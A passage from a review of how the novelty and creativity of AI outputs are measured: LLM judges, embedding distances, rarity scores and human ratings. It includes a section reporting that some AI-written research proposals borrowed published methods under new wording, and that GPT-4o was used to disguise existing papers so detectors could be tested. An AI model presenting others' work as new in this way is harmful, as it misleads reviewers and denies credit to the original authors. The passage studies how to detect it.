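Even the high correlations are partly a result of the study design. One of the five sampling methods was ordinary sampling, and its answers were also the reference answers. The judge gave them almost exactly 1 and their embedding distance was close to 0, so the two scores were almost bound to agree on a fifth of the data. Without those answers, the correlation between the judge and the embeddings across single answers falls from 0.79 to 0.70. Very bad answers may also have raised the correlation, because an answer that ignores the task will look distant on almost any measure. On one set of writing tasks, verbalized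 sampling with the smallest model got 4.50 for novelty and 1.13 out of 5 for quality.

Chen and colleagues also checked reliability by randomly splitting the prompts in half 500 times and recalculating the 60 averages on each half. They found correlations between the halves of at least 0.969 for every score, and conclude that the scores disagree because they measure different things, not because they are noisy. That is convincing for the averages, but it doesn't explain the low agreement within a prompt, because nobody ran a similar check on single answers. The judge used a fairly random sampling setting and could give only five different marks, so many of the ten answers must have tied, and chance may have separated others.

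Part of the disagreement arises because the n-gram score is already close to its maximum for answers that the judge rated 2 or 3, while the embedding distance keeps rising up to a rating of 5. Matching runs of words can separate a near-copy from a fresh text, but it does little to separate mildly unusual texts from very unusual ones.

The choice of encoder made little difference to novelty scores. Three encoders agreed at 0.91 to 0.94 on single answers, and each correlated with the judge at about 0.7. The encoder mattered more for diversity, whose correlation with the judge across the 60 averages was 0.67 with one encoder and 0.52 with another.

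Changing the judge had a larger effect. Five LLM judges rated 950 answers by one of the models, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.654 for novelty but only 0.392 for diversity, on which Gemini was the most lenient. The study has no human ratings, and Chen and colleagues point out that agreement between judges shows they are consistent but not that they are correct.

### Experts, other readers and machines

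For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) asked 60 people and 60 language models to write five-sentence stories containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and to avoid the obvious plot. After they removed stories that were too short or too long, 431 remained. Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience rated all of them. Ninety-six people without such experience rated 273, with five ratings per story, and three language models also served as judges.

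The researchers then tested which automatic scores predicted the creativity ratings. One score was a story's average cosine distance from all other stories prompted with the same three words. They call this semantic diversity, but it measures each story's novelty relative to the others. The last three rows of the table are regression coefficients, apparently in standard deviations, with the other scores held constant.

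| | Experts | Non-experts | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of human stories (1–5) | 3.58 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Average rating of AI stories (1–5) | 2.33 | 3.65 | 4.26 |
| Distance from the other stories | +0.56 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
| Number of different words | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.42 |
| The score they call "novelty" | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.21 |

Experts gave higher ratings to stories that were unlike the rest, while non-experts and language models preferred stories with a larger vocabulary. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that expert ratings generally correlate with the automatic scores. This is true of distance from other stories and, weakly, of two more scores, but not of the score named novelty. That score measures how much a story's words differ in meaning and compares the result with the same measure for the whole collection. Any deviation counts, so a story whose words are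 unusually similar in meaning can also score as novel.

The coefficient of 0.56 is weaker support for cosine distance than it looks, because the analysis pools human and AI stories without accounting for who wrote them. The models' stories were much alike. "In the heart of the" appears 33 times in them, whereas no five-word phrase appears more than twice in the human stories. If, to use invented numbers, any two AI stories were 0.10 apart and every other pair 0.20 apart, then with 60 stories of each kind, every AI story would average 0.15 and every human story 0.20. The score would only distinguish AI stories from human ones, and experts who preferred the human stories for any reason would appear to reward distance. The other two groups preferred the AI stories, which could explain why their coefficients have the opposite sign. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether, among the human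 stories, the more distant ones got higher marks.

The experts also guessed each story's author and were right 94% of the time, so their opinion of machine writing may have influenced their creativity ratings. The non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time but still rated the AI stories more than a point higher. Some of them did complain of "lots of pointless adjectives".

Tutone and colleagues, who reported a low correlation for the Creativity Index, agree with this study about LLM judges but not about automatic scores. In both studies, the judges favored machine-written stories much more than the evidence from human readers justifies, apparently for similar reasons. Llama's creativity marks were associated mainly with how elaborate a story was, while people's were associated with novelty, originality, surprise and value. Even among the human-written stories, the rank correlation between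 Llama's marks and people's was only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Tutone and colleagues found that correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. They also analysed human and machine stories separately, to remove the effect of authorship, and found no strong correlation in either group. Unlike the non-experts in the earlier study, their readers did not find the AI stories significantly more creative. Longer stories, newer models and Reddit users instead of paid volunteers could each have contributed to this difference.

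The two studies measured different distances, so their findings about scores conflict less than they seem to. Tutone and colleagues used an embedding score that compares the sentences within one story. Stories with higher scores tended to get lower ratings, perhaps because a story is hard to follow when its sentences have little to do with each other. They couldn't have measured distance from other stories written to the same prompt, because each of their 200 stories had its own prompt.

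## Distance from earlier solutions and earlier papers

An AI agent that tries to solve the same problem ten times leaves a record of its attempts, so the earlier ones are an obvious reference set for measuring the novelty of each new one. Bhushan and colleagues used such records to test several novelty formulas against the same human labels.

Each agent uses a language model to plan a solution, write the code, run it and try again. The agents worked on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. One task was to recognize diseases in photographs of cassava leaves. A run lasted up to eight hours and ten attempts. An attempt ended when the code produced a valid score.

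Two master's students and an undergraduate, all with experience in machine learning, rated 300 attempts from 0 to 4 by how far each departed from the earlier ones in its run. An attempt rated 0 (routine) repeats an earlier approach with little change, such as a new learning rate. An attempt rated 1 recombines parts the agent has already used, one rated 2 adds something new within the same framework, and one rated 3 does both. An attempt rated 4 (transformational) reframes the problem.

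### The formulas compared

In the table, d is the cosine distance between two attempts' embeddings, each computed from the attempt's plan and code. The last column gives the Spearman correlation with the labels.

| Measure | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | smallest d to any earlier attempt | 0.637 |
| Centroid | d to the average of the earlier embeddings | 0.589 |
| Mean | average d over all earlier attempts | 0.503 |
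| Graph insertion cost | 1 + links to earlier attempts with a cosine similarity above 0.4 | −0.329 |
| New concepts, strict | share of the attempt's concepts that never appeared before | 0.508 |
| New concepts, graded | average of 1 − exp(−c²/σ²) over the attempt's concepts | 0.539 |
| LLM judges | mark from 0 to 4 | 0.544 to 0.732 |

Both concept measures use a small language model to list three to ten concepts in each attempt, such as "cross-validation". The strict version counts "k-fold validation" as entirely new even if the earlier list included "cross-validation". The graded version uses c, the distance from a concept to the closest earlier one, and a parameter σ, which is 0.3 by default. With that default, a near-synonym at a distance of 0.1 counts as only 0.11 new, and a concept at 0.5 counts as 0.94 new. Neither version gives credit for recombining old parts, although the annotators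 rated recombinations above plain repeats.

The best judge was GPT-5 at 0.732, and the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B, did worse than the nearest-neighbour distance. The judges had an advantage because their prompt contained the annotators' rubric and detailed rules for borderline cases. A distance formula can't use written instructions, such as to treat a new learning rate as routine.

### Why the closest attempt matters most

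The annotators were in effect asking whether the agent had done this before, and one earlier attempt is enough to answer that question. In an invented example, an agent tries decision trees, then four neural networks, and on its sixth attempt returns to the trees with a slightly different learning rate. The sixth attempt is at a distance of 0.02 from the first and 0.40 from each of the others, so its nearest-neighbour score is 0.02 but its mean score is 0.32. If the agent had instead tried something new, at a distance of 0.25 from all five earlier attempts, both scores would be 0.25. The mean therefore rates the repeat as more novel than the new idea.

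The centroid rule has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity between a new attempt and the centroid equals the attempt's average similarity to the earlier attempts divided by the centroid's length. The centroid is shorter when the earlier attempts were more varied, so for the same mean distance, an attempt gets a lower novelty score after a varied history than after a uniform one. This makes sense, because an agent that has tried many things has less left to discover.

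The order of the three rules fits this explanation, but the nearest neighbour's lead over the centroid could be chance, because their 95% intervals overlap (0.565 to 0.700 and 0.510 to 0.659). The real uncertainty is probably larger, since these intervals match the standard formula for 300 independent observations and attempts from the same run are not independent.

Timing may have helped the nearest-neighbour rule too. The smallest distance tends to shrink as earlier attempts accumulate, and the agents' novelty also fell during a run as they moved from exploring to fine-tuning. Two quantities that both fall over time will correlate even if neither is very informative about a particular attempt. Bhushan and colleagues checked that the judge's errors didn't depend on an attempt's position in the run, but they report no such check for the distances.

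### A formula with the wrong sign

Insertion cost measures familiarity, although its name suggests novelty, because it rises with the number of links to similar earlier attempts. An attempt unlike any before it has no links and scores 1, the minimum, while one that resembles all nine earlier attempts scores 10. We should therefore expect the negative correlation.

Reversing the sign would give 0.329, which is still the weakest result in the table. The threshold of 0.4 is probably too low, because ten programs for the same competition are likely to be more similar than that. If nearly every pair is linked, the formula just counts earlier attempts, and the result is −0.329 mostly because later attempts were less novel. Without the human labels, a researcher could easily have used this formula and reported that the agents became more creative over time.

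### Thousands of human solutions

For H-creativity, or novelty relative to people, a judge would have to compare each attempt with as many as 3,747 public notebooks by human competitors. That is too many to read in full, so Bhushan and colleagues used two stages:

1. A language model summarizes every solution, human or machine, in at most 200 words. An encoder embeds the summaries and retrieves the human solutions closest to the agent's.
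2. GPT-5 compares the agent's solution with these neighbours on six points, including the core algorithm, the representation of the data and the way the solution divides up the problem. A point counts as different only if the agent differs from every neighbour on it. The final mark runs from 0 (derivative) to 4 (fundamentally novel).

The second stage is included because two solutions can be far apart in the embedding space for trivial reasons. But, as in the SmolLM search, it checks only what the first stage finds, and a search for solutions that are similar overall may miss a notebook that uses the agent's unusual algorithm in an otherwise different program. The judge would then treat the algorithm as new even though somebody had already used it.

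GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42 on this scale, compared with 0.74 for human notebooks that reached gold-medal level, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze. The smaller Qwen3-32B scored 0.84 or 0.80, depending on the agent software, neither significantly different from the gold average. Yet only 21% of GPT-5's runs reached medal level. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the agents try new approaches but can't turn them into better results.

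The comparison is uneven because it sets all the agents' attempts against only medal-winning human notebooks, which were bound to perform better. The notebooks also date from after the competitions closed, when their writers could borrow from everything others had shared, and this alone could make them look derivative. A score of 1.42 is also modest, since 1 means the same overall strategy as a human solution with one real tweak, and 2 means a difference on one major point.

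### What the human labels cover

The annotators compared attempts only with the same agent's earlier attempts. No one rated the agents' solutions against the human ones, and GPT-5 made that comparison with a different prompt, a different scale and a selected set of references. The correlation of 0.732 therefore doesn't show that GPT-5's scores for that comparison match human judgement.

Bhushan and colleagues ran one check on the score. They scored solutions that agents had written for a different kind of competition, such as an image program entered for a text task, and these averaged 2.39. The agents' real solutions scored well below that, so they weren't unrelated to the task. But the check doesn't show whether a person would notice the difference between a solution scoring 0.74 and one scoring 1.42.

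Similar judges have failed on research papers. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) altered the reference set and tested whether novelty scores changed as they should. One system, RAG-Novelty, uses a language model to rate a paper's novelty with the help of similar papers retrieved from the reference set. Adding an exact copy of the paper to that set lowered its score only 28% of the time. When Liu and Zhai gave the system papers retrieved for a different paper, its correlation with reviewers' novelty scores fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. The model was apparently rating the title and abstract without using the retrieved papers.

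OpenNovelty, which has to cite the earlier work behind its verdict, did much better, tracing every exact copy and at least 96% of paraphrases. The judge in the Kaggle study also has to compare point by point, so it may perform more like OpenNovelty than RAG-Novelty. Planting reworded copies of the agents' solutions among the human notebooks would test this.

Judges may also favor machine-written ideas, as they favored machine-written stories. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models rate hypotheses from scientific papers alongside AI-generated hypotheses on the same puzzles. On a nine-point scale for novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the researchers' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 6.67 and 4.36. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder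 and Poria (2026) found that language-model judges also preferred AI-generated research questions, while human experts preferred the questions behind the published papers. In the Kaggle results, Qwen's solutions scored about the same as the gold-medal notebooks, which doesn't suggest that judges favor all machine-written solutions, but a smaller bias could still explain part of GPT-5's lead.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the judgement. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six models to pick the more novel of two research ideas. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its choice on more than half of the pairs. In the Kaggle study, removing parts of the prompt only lowered the correlation to between 0.684 and 0.712, but this again applied to the comparison with the agent's own attempts.

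### Crowded and sparse fields

Research papers pose a further problem for distance scores, because some fields are more crowded than others. A routine idea in a field with few papers may be further from its neighbours than an original idea in a busy one. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, proposed relative neighbour density, which compares an idea's surroundings with those of its neighbours:

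ND(x) = average cosine distance from x to its 50 closest papers

score(x) = percentage of x's 100 closest papers whose ND is no larger than ND(x)

A larger ND means a sparser neighbourhood, despite the name. Suppose an idea in a busy field has an ND of 0.20 and its four neighbours (simplified from 100) have values of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.22. Its ND is at least as large as those of three of the four neighbours, so it scores 75. An idea in a quiet field has an ND of 0.30, but its neighbours have 0.28, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.36, so it scores 25. Plain distance would rank the second idea as more novel, but the relative score ranks the first higher.

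The local outlier factor, an older measure, works similarly but divides the average density of an idea's neighbours by the density of the idea itself, so a value above 1 means the idea is unusually isolated. *Novelty-focused R&D landscaping using transformer and local outlier factor* (2024) applied it to research proposals.

Wang and colleagues tested their score with a database of about 28 million papers. The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a novel paper scores higher than a non-novel one, so guessing gives 0.5.

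| Test papers | Relative density | Plain distance to the five closest papers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (NeurIPS) | 0.820 | 0.856 |
| Medicine (*Nature Medicine*) | 0.765 | 0.699 |
| Both fields mixed | 0.795 | 0.362 |

In the mixed test, plain distance scored 0.362, which is worse than guessing. This can happen if typical distances are larger in machine learning, so that an old machine-learning paper outscores a new medical one. But 0.362 is lower than we would expect from simply pooling the two test sets. Comparisons within the same field would contribute 0.39 even if every comparison across fields came out wrong, and if all the scores in one field were above all those in the other, the pooled result would be at least 0.62. So unless mixing the fields also changed the scores within each one, the mixed set must have had a different make-up, perhaps with most of the novel papers from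 one field and most of the old ones from the other. An ordinary mixture of papers would probably show the same problem in a milder form.

The labels are also a weak test of novelty. The papers labeled novel were recent ones from these two venues, and those labeled "non-novel" were among the most cited from earlier years. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, counts as non-novel because many later papers resemble it. A density score is very good at detecting that a paper has many similar papers, but it doesn't distinguish an original paper from the later papers that resemble it. Recent papers also haven't had time to attract followers, so a score can do well on this test partly by separating newer papers from older ones.

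Wang and colleagues show that the corrected scores should have the same distribution in every field. This lets researchers compare scores across fields, but they could never use the method to find that one field is more inventive than another.

### When the precedent isn't the closest paper

Liu and Zhai tested relative density and a plain nearest-neighbour distance on ten sets of AI papers. Adding an exact copy or a paraphrase of a paper to the reference set lowered both scores at least 97% of the time. Borrowing from several sources was harder to detect. When they reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and inserted each one into a different earlier paper, the nearest-neighbour score fell in 66% of cases and relative density in 53%.

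They also collected 197 real cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the reference set lowered the nearest-neighbour score in only 25% of them. In the rest the score didn't change, because the named paper was not the closest to the one under review. Named papers typically ranked eighth in closeness. The nearest-neighbour rule, which did best with nine earlier attempts, is therefore much less useful with a thousand papers on the same topic, many of which resemble the new one without having anticipated it. Liu and Zhai suggest using the closest 20 or so, which would include the named paper more than half the time.

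Distance scores also agree poorly with expert ratings of research ideas. In *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), scores from three encoders had correlations of 0.157 to 0.333 with expert novelty ratings. Bao and colleagues had scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, and semantic distance was little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel. But scientists did find a hypothesis less novel the more semantically similar it was to their own. As in the Kaggle study, the embeddings were more useful when the rater knew the reference set well.

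### Borrowed methods in new words

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was plagiarized and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 14 that earlier studies had published as showcase examples. The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (every step of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant substantial borrowing from two or three papers.

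They gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of the 50 documents). Some of the other authors couldn't be reached. All the documents that scored 5 had passed an automatic check in which a language model searched for similar papers and compared them with the document.

One showcase proposal measures how uncertain a language model is by building a "resonance graph". The experts matched it step by step to a 2023 paper that uses a "weighted adjacency matrix". A graph is a set of points with links between them, and an adjacency matrix is a table of those links, so the two terms describe the same thing. Expert reviewers in the earlier study missed the match, probably because they were asked to rate the proposal rather than look for its source.

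A distance score can easily miss this kind of copying too. The embedding of a whole proposal reflects its topic, motivation and vocabulary as well as its method, and the new wording changes most of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proposal is at a distance of 0.30 from its source but 0.25 from an unrelated paper on uncertainty that uses similar language. The nearest-neighbour score is then 0.25, and if that is normal for the topic, the proposal doesn't stand out. Liu and Zhai's paraphrases were easier to catch because they restated the same paper without disguising it as a different project.

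Gupta and Pruthi measured how much of the difficulty lies in finding the source. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals and tested two language models as detectors:

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a paper search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

When given the source, both models usually detected the copying. Gupta and Pruthi tested 36 disguised papers on OpenScholar, which searches 237 million embedded passages, and on Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker. Neither tool detected any of the 36.

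The 24% is hard to interpret without a comparison group. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, and they did not examine any human-written proposals in the same way. Researchers also reuse each other's methods under new names, sometimes without knowing it. The source authors were a useful check, and in four cases they lowered the score by two points or more, but people may also be quick to recognize their own work in someone else's.

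*IdeaTaste* (2026), a newer comparison that does include human work, measured how much of each document's problem, motivation, approach and research plan already appeared in papers from 2025 or earlier. In the field of automated research, proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash overlapped with the earlier literature less than human papers from 2026 did. But some of the human papers followed up on the same research group's earlier work, and so naturally overlapped with it. The automatic judge also compared each document only with its nearest papers, so a proposal that borrowed a method in new words would have counted as having little overlap if the search missed the source.

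## Rarity of a single image, and whether viewers agree

Collections of images have crowded and sparse regions, so the same distance can be large for one picture and small for another. *Example-Based Image Synthesis via Randomized Patch-Matching* (Ren, Romano and Elad, 2016) accounts for this by dividing one distance by another. The researchers' program assembled handwritten digits and faces from small patches of existing pictures, and they wanted to check that it wasn't just copying.

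originality = (distance from the generated image to its nearest training image) / (distance from that training image to its own nearest neighbour)

An image counts as new if the ratio is at least 1. The patch program's digits averaged 1.04, close to the 1.09 average for real digits kept out of the training set. Digits from a neural network called DRAW averaged 0.622.

Random noise would also get a high ratio, so Ren and colleagues consider originality only after checking that the images are plausible. Duplicates in the training set can also inflate the ratio. If the nearest training image has an exact copy, the denominator is 0, and an image that differs from both by a single pixel gets an infinite score.

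### Shifted and repainted copies

Ren and colleagues compared images pixel by pixel. They subtracted the brightness values, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. For faces they used only the central pixels, because hair and clothes vary so much.

Pixel distance exaggerates small shifts. If a row of six pixels with alternating black and white stripes, 0 1 0 1 0 1, moves one pixel to the left, it becomes 1 0 1 0 1 0. Every pixel changes by 1, so the distance from the original is √6, or 2.45. A plain grey row, with every pixel at 0.5, is only 1.22 away, so the shifted copy scores twice as new as the blank row. Colour causes a similar problem. If we write each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, repainting a red bicycle blue changes each of its pixels by √2, or 1.41, while deleting the bicycle from a black background changes them by only 1.

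The structural similarity index is less strict. It compares the average brightness and contrast of two patches and checks whether their light and dark parts coincide. It ranges from −1 to 1, and (1 − similarity)/2 converts it to a distance from 0 to 1. For the table, we treat our row as one patch and omit two small constants from the index.

| Change to the striped row | Pixel distance | Structural distance |
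|---|---|---|
| Half as bright | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Replaced by plain grey | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 2.45 | 1.00 |

Dimming now matters much less, but the shifted copy gets the largest possible distance. Few pictures consist of one-pixel stripes. In ordinary pictures, the problem is worst for fine detail such as hair or wheel spokes.

In *CreativeGAN*, Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari (2021) used structural distance on bicycles. Their method found the most unusual bicycles produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a discriminator. It then identified which part made each one unusual and edited the generator to produce that part more often. They measured the distance from the new bicycles to the 50 most similar of 4,775 human-made designs, once with structural distance and once with embeddings.

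Both distances rose in six of the seven edits. In the seventh, a new handlebar, the structural distance fell. Rashad and colleagues had used the embedding score to choose the unusual parts, so it was likely to rise when those parts became more common. Structural distance is a more independent check, but it was slow to compute, and they used only 100 bicycles per edit for it, compared with 10,000 for the embeddings. One edit produced some bicycles with distorted frames or no saddle, and such faults could count as novelty under either measure. The researchers left expert judgement to future work.

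### The smallest sphere

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Rarity Score*, used embeddings throughout and gave each generated image its own score. Their method has three steps:

1. An encoder embeds 30,000 real images and the generated images.
2. Each real image gets a sphere just large enough to reach its third-closest real neighbour. Spheres are small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones.
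3. The program finds every sphere that contains the generated image. The rarity score is the radius of the smallest.

The distances are straight-line distances, so the length of an embedding matters as well as its direction.

Suppose there are five real images and the encoder turns each into two numbers. A (0, 0), B (1, 0) and C (0, 1) are close together, while D (5, 0) and E (5, 4) are far from the others and from each other. For simplicity, each sphere reaches only the nearest neighbour, so the spheres around A, B and C have a radius of 1 and those around D and E have a radius of 4. The table lists the scores of five generated images, along with the 2016 ratio computed on the same embeddings.

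| Generated image | Distance to nearest real image | 2016 ratio | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (5, 2) | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| (5, 0), a copy of D | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (2.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| (−1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | none |

The first image lies inside B's small sphere and D's large one. Its score is the smaller radius, 1, which makes sense for an image at the edge of the cluster.

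The copy of D gets the highest score in the table. D is rare, so an exact copy of it also counts as rare. The rarity score measures how sparse a region is, not whether the picture in it already exists, so anyone worried about copying would also need to check the nearest-neighbour distance.

Han and colleagues tested the score mainly by looking at the pictures. Among generated faces, clear, formal portraits scored lowest and faces with colourful make-up or fancy hats scored highest. For a generator trained on wild animals, typical tigers scored lowest and pale lionesses highest. These examples are persuasive, but nobody asked viewers to rate the pictures with scores in between.

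### Images outside every sphere

The last image in the table is no further from the crowd than the one above it, but it lies on the side away from D, where no sphere contains it, so its score is undefined. The score of an image at (100, 100) would also be undefined. Han and colleagues excluded such images because they couldn't guarantee the images' quality, and one of their examples is a botched picture.

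As a result, no generated image can score higher than the radius of the largest sphere around a real image. The score can be used to identify rare examples of a known kind of picture, such as a portrait with an uncommon hat, but it can't measure the novelty of a picture unlike anything in the collection, which by most definitions would be the most novel.

On the same embeddings, the 2016 rule would count as new every image that the rarity score leaves unrated. An image outside every sphere is outside the sphere of its nearest real image, so it is further from that real image than the real image's third-closest neighbour is. It is therefore also further away than the closest neighbour, which makes the ratio greater than 1.

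Many images fall into this gap. Han and colleagues chose the third neighbor partly because it kept the share of unscored images below 30%. A follow-up paper, *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025), found that 31% of ordinary faces from the generator StyleGAN2 fell outside every sphere. A sampling method that favors sparse regions raised the average rarity from 18.88 to 24.71, but it also raised the unscored share to 61%. The higher average covers only the 39% of images close enough to real ones to be scored, so average rarity should always be reported with the unscored share.

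Lee and colleagues found sharp faces without visible faults among the unscored images, and explain that the spheres don't cover the whole region of plausible faces. A density model would avoid this gap because it can rate any point in the space. The one they trained correlated with the rarity score at 0.815 on the generated images that had both scores.

In *Anomaly Score*, Hwang (2024) compared the rarity score with people's opinions of whether generated images looked natural. Among four example images, the one with the lowest rarity score looked natural to only 14% of participants. Another, which 79% found natural, was an outlier and received no score. Four hand-picked images can't show how often this happens, and naturalness isn't the same as novelty, but they do show that an image can fall inside a small sphere without most participants finding it natural.

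### Rare for whom?

An image's rarity score also depends on the encoder. Han and colleagues scored the same faces with three encoders. VGG16, trained to recognize objects, gave high scores to painted faces. DINO, trained on unlabeled images, gave high scores to faces seen from unusual angles. CLIP, trained on pictures and their captions, gave babies' faces some of the lowest scores, perhaps because babies look more alike than adults do.

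The collection of real images matters just as much. Lee and colleagues searched StyleGAN2 for variations of a face that lay in sparser regions, then had another program describe the results. The share of people wearing hats rose from 7.8% to 11.0%, and the share over seventy from 0.20% to 0.45%. The share of non-white faces rose from 35.3% to 38.5%, because white faces make up 63% of the real collection. The largest of these changes was in faces turned away from the camera, which rose from 44.8% to 54.3%. A photographer probably wouldn't call a face original because it is turned to the side, and an old man's face is unusual only in a collection with few old men.

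### Labels for strange digits and shoes

A more direct test compares several scores with people's labels for the same images. Das, Quanz and colleagues did this in *Toward a Neuro-Inspired Creative Decoder* (2020), using small grey pictures of handwritten digits and fashion items. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. To get odder pictures, they switched on normally quiet neurons in the half of the network that rebuilds the image.

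Nine people labelled about 500 images from each collection as creative, novel but not creative, neither, or inconclusive. The researchers computed four kinds of score:

- The neighbour score is the 2016 ratio again, applied to the codes and extended to the five closest neighbours.
- Reconstruction distance is the gap between an image and the closest version the autoencoder can rebuild. A network that has seen only digits will rebuild a boot badly.
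- Entropy is high when a classifier trained on the collection can't decide what the image shows.
- The one-class score comes from a program that learns the boundary of the ordinary images. Lower scores mean less typical images.

| Average score | Digits: neither | Digits: novel, not creative | Fashion: neither | Fashion: novel, not creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
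| Reconstruction distance | 3.08 | 5.49 | 3.67 | 5.75 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| One-class score | 492 | 435 | 435 | 489 |

Reconstruction distance showed the clearest difference. For fashion items, the one-class score wrongly rated the novel images as more typical than those labelled "neither", though it gave the creative images a low average of 342. Among digits, entropy was highest for the inconclusive images (0.65), so some of the images that puzzled people seem to have been hard for the classifier to classify too.

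The scores were better at detecting novelty than creativity. When Das and colleagues trained the autoencoder on both collections together, switching on the quiet neurons raised the average reconstruction distance from 1.59 to 4.91. The share of images labelled novel but not creative rose from 17% to 54%, while the share labelled creative rose only from 23% to 26%.

Part of the agreement comes from how Das and colleagues assembled the image set. Some images came from the normal network and some from altered versions of it, so a score that detects alteration would match the labels fairly well. The researchers also added altered images that had already passed a filter based on neighbour distance, reconstruction distance and entropy, which increased the number of extreme scores and made a difference between the labels easier to find.

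They then trained a classifier to predict from the scores whether people had called a fashion image creative. The best single score was right 60.7% of the time, and a combination of scores was right 71.0% of the time. But people labelled at most 27% of any method's fashion images creative. If "not creative" covered all the other images, answering "not creative" every time would be right at least 73% of the time. The result is only encouraging if the researchers balanced the two groups first or left out the middle category.

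The labels are also questionable. Consensus required only three matching votes, which are guaranteed when nine people choose among four labels. An earlier version of the study, with ten annotators and more options, had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) between −0.47 and −0.38. Those values indicate less agreement than expected by chance, and they are impossible with ten raters per image, because with n raters this kappa can't fall below −1/(n − 1), or −0.11 for ten. Either only two or three people rated each image or there is a mistake in the calculation. Das and colleagues call that earlier study problematic and revised the labels because of it.

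### Clear in a group, invisible alone

Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-Based Subset Scanning*, reused these labels. They looked for creative images by checking which of the generator's neurons were unusually active. For each neuron and each image, the program calculates a p-value, roughly the share of 250 ordinary images that activated the neuron at least as strongly. It then searches for a group of images and neurons with more small p-values than chance would produce.

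A group of images provides more evidence than a single image. Suppose 8% of the p-values are below 0.05, when we would expect 5%. With 100 p-values, the statistic that Cintas and colleagues use is 0.8. With 1,000, it is 8.1, although the excess is the same proportion.

The table gives the AUROC for telling creative images from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 0.5. In the group tests, half of the images in the unusual groups were creative.

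| Images | Groups, neurons | Single images, neurons | Single images, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.991 | 0.531 | 0.255 |
| Fashion items | 0.990 | 0.596 | 0.381 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.626 | 0.490 |

The method is nearly perfect for groups of images but close to useless for single ones. The pixel results for digits are well below 0.5, so creative digits usually looked *less* anomalous than ordinary ones. Even the group result may mostly reflect the alteration to the network rather than creativity, because the altered network makes its odd pictures by switching on quiet neurons, and the method detects neurons that are more active than usual.

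Cintas and colleagues also tried the method on paintings generated by ArtGAN, for which they had no labels. Ten volunteers judged whether each image in three sets of eleven was creative compared with an ordinary output of the generator. On average, they found 78% of the selected images creative. We can't tell how good that is without a similar figure for images the method did not select.

The more familiar scores differed in how well they separated the paintings the method had picked as creative from the rest. Reconstruction distance hardly separated them, averaging 59.0 for the picked paintings and 58.1 for the others, with a spread of about 5 in each group. The one-class score did separate them (5.81 against 6.59). The volunteers didn't sort the paintings into these two groups, so this only compares the scores with another automatic method.

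The volunteers' written comments may be more useful than the 78% figure. They tended to call a picture creative if one property had changed, such as the palette or the structure. They rejected pictures that were too similar to the original, were blurred, or had lost the original's structure altogether. As with the verbs in Heinen and Johnson's experiment, a medium distance seems to work best.

### A model told what the raters looked for

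Photographs and illustrations from the web are a harder test than digits because their novelty depends on what they show. In *Estimating Image Creativity*, Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026) had 11 people rate the novelty of 45 such images from 1 to 7. The instructions defined novelty by comparison with what we see in everyday life. No image averaged above 5. The researchers then tried to predict the average ratings with three kinds of program.

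The first was a standard image classifier, retrained on the ratings. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 65%, and its training was unstable. This is weak evidence about such networks in general, because 45 pictures are very few to learn from, even with forty rotated versions of each.

The second was an anomaly detector called mean-shift, the closest of the three to a distance score. It measured how much each image differed from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For images that people had rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for novelty, the average anomaly scores were 0.64, 0.63, 0.75, 0.61 and 0.51, so the images rated most novel had the lowest average score. A better reference set might have helped, since CIFAR-10 covers very little of everyday life.

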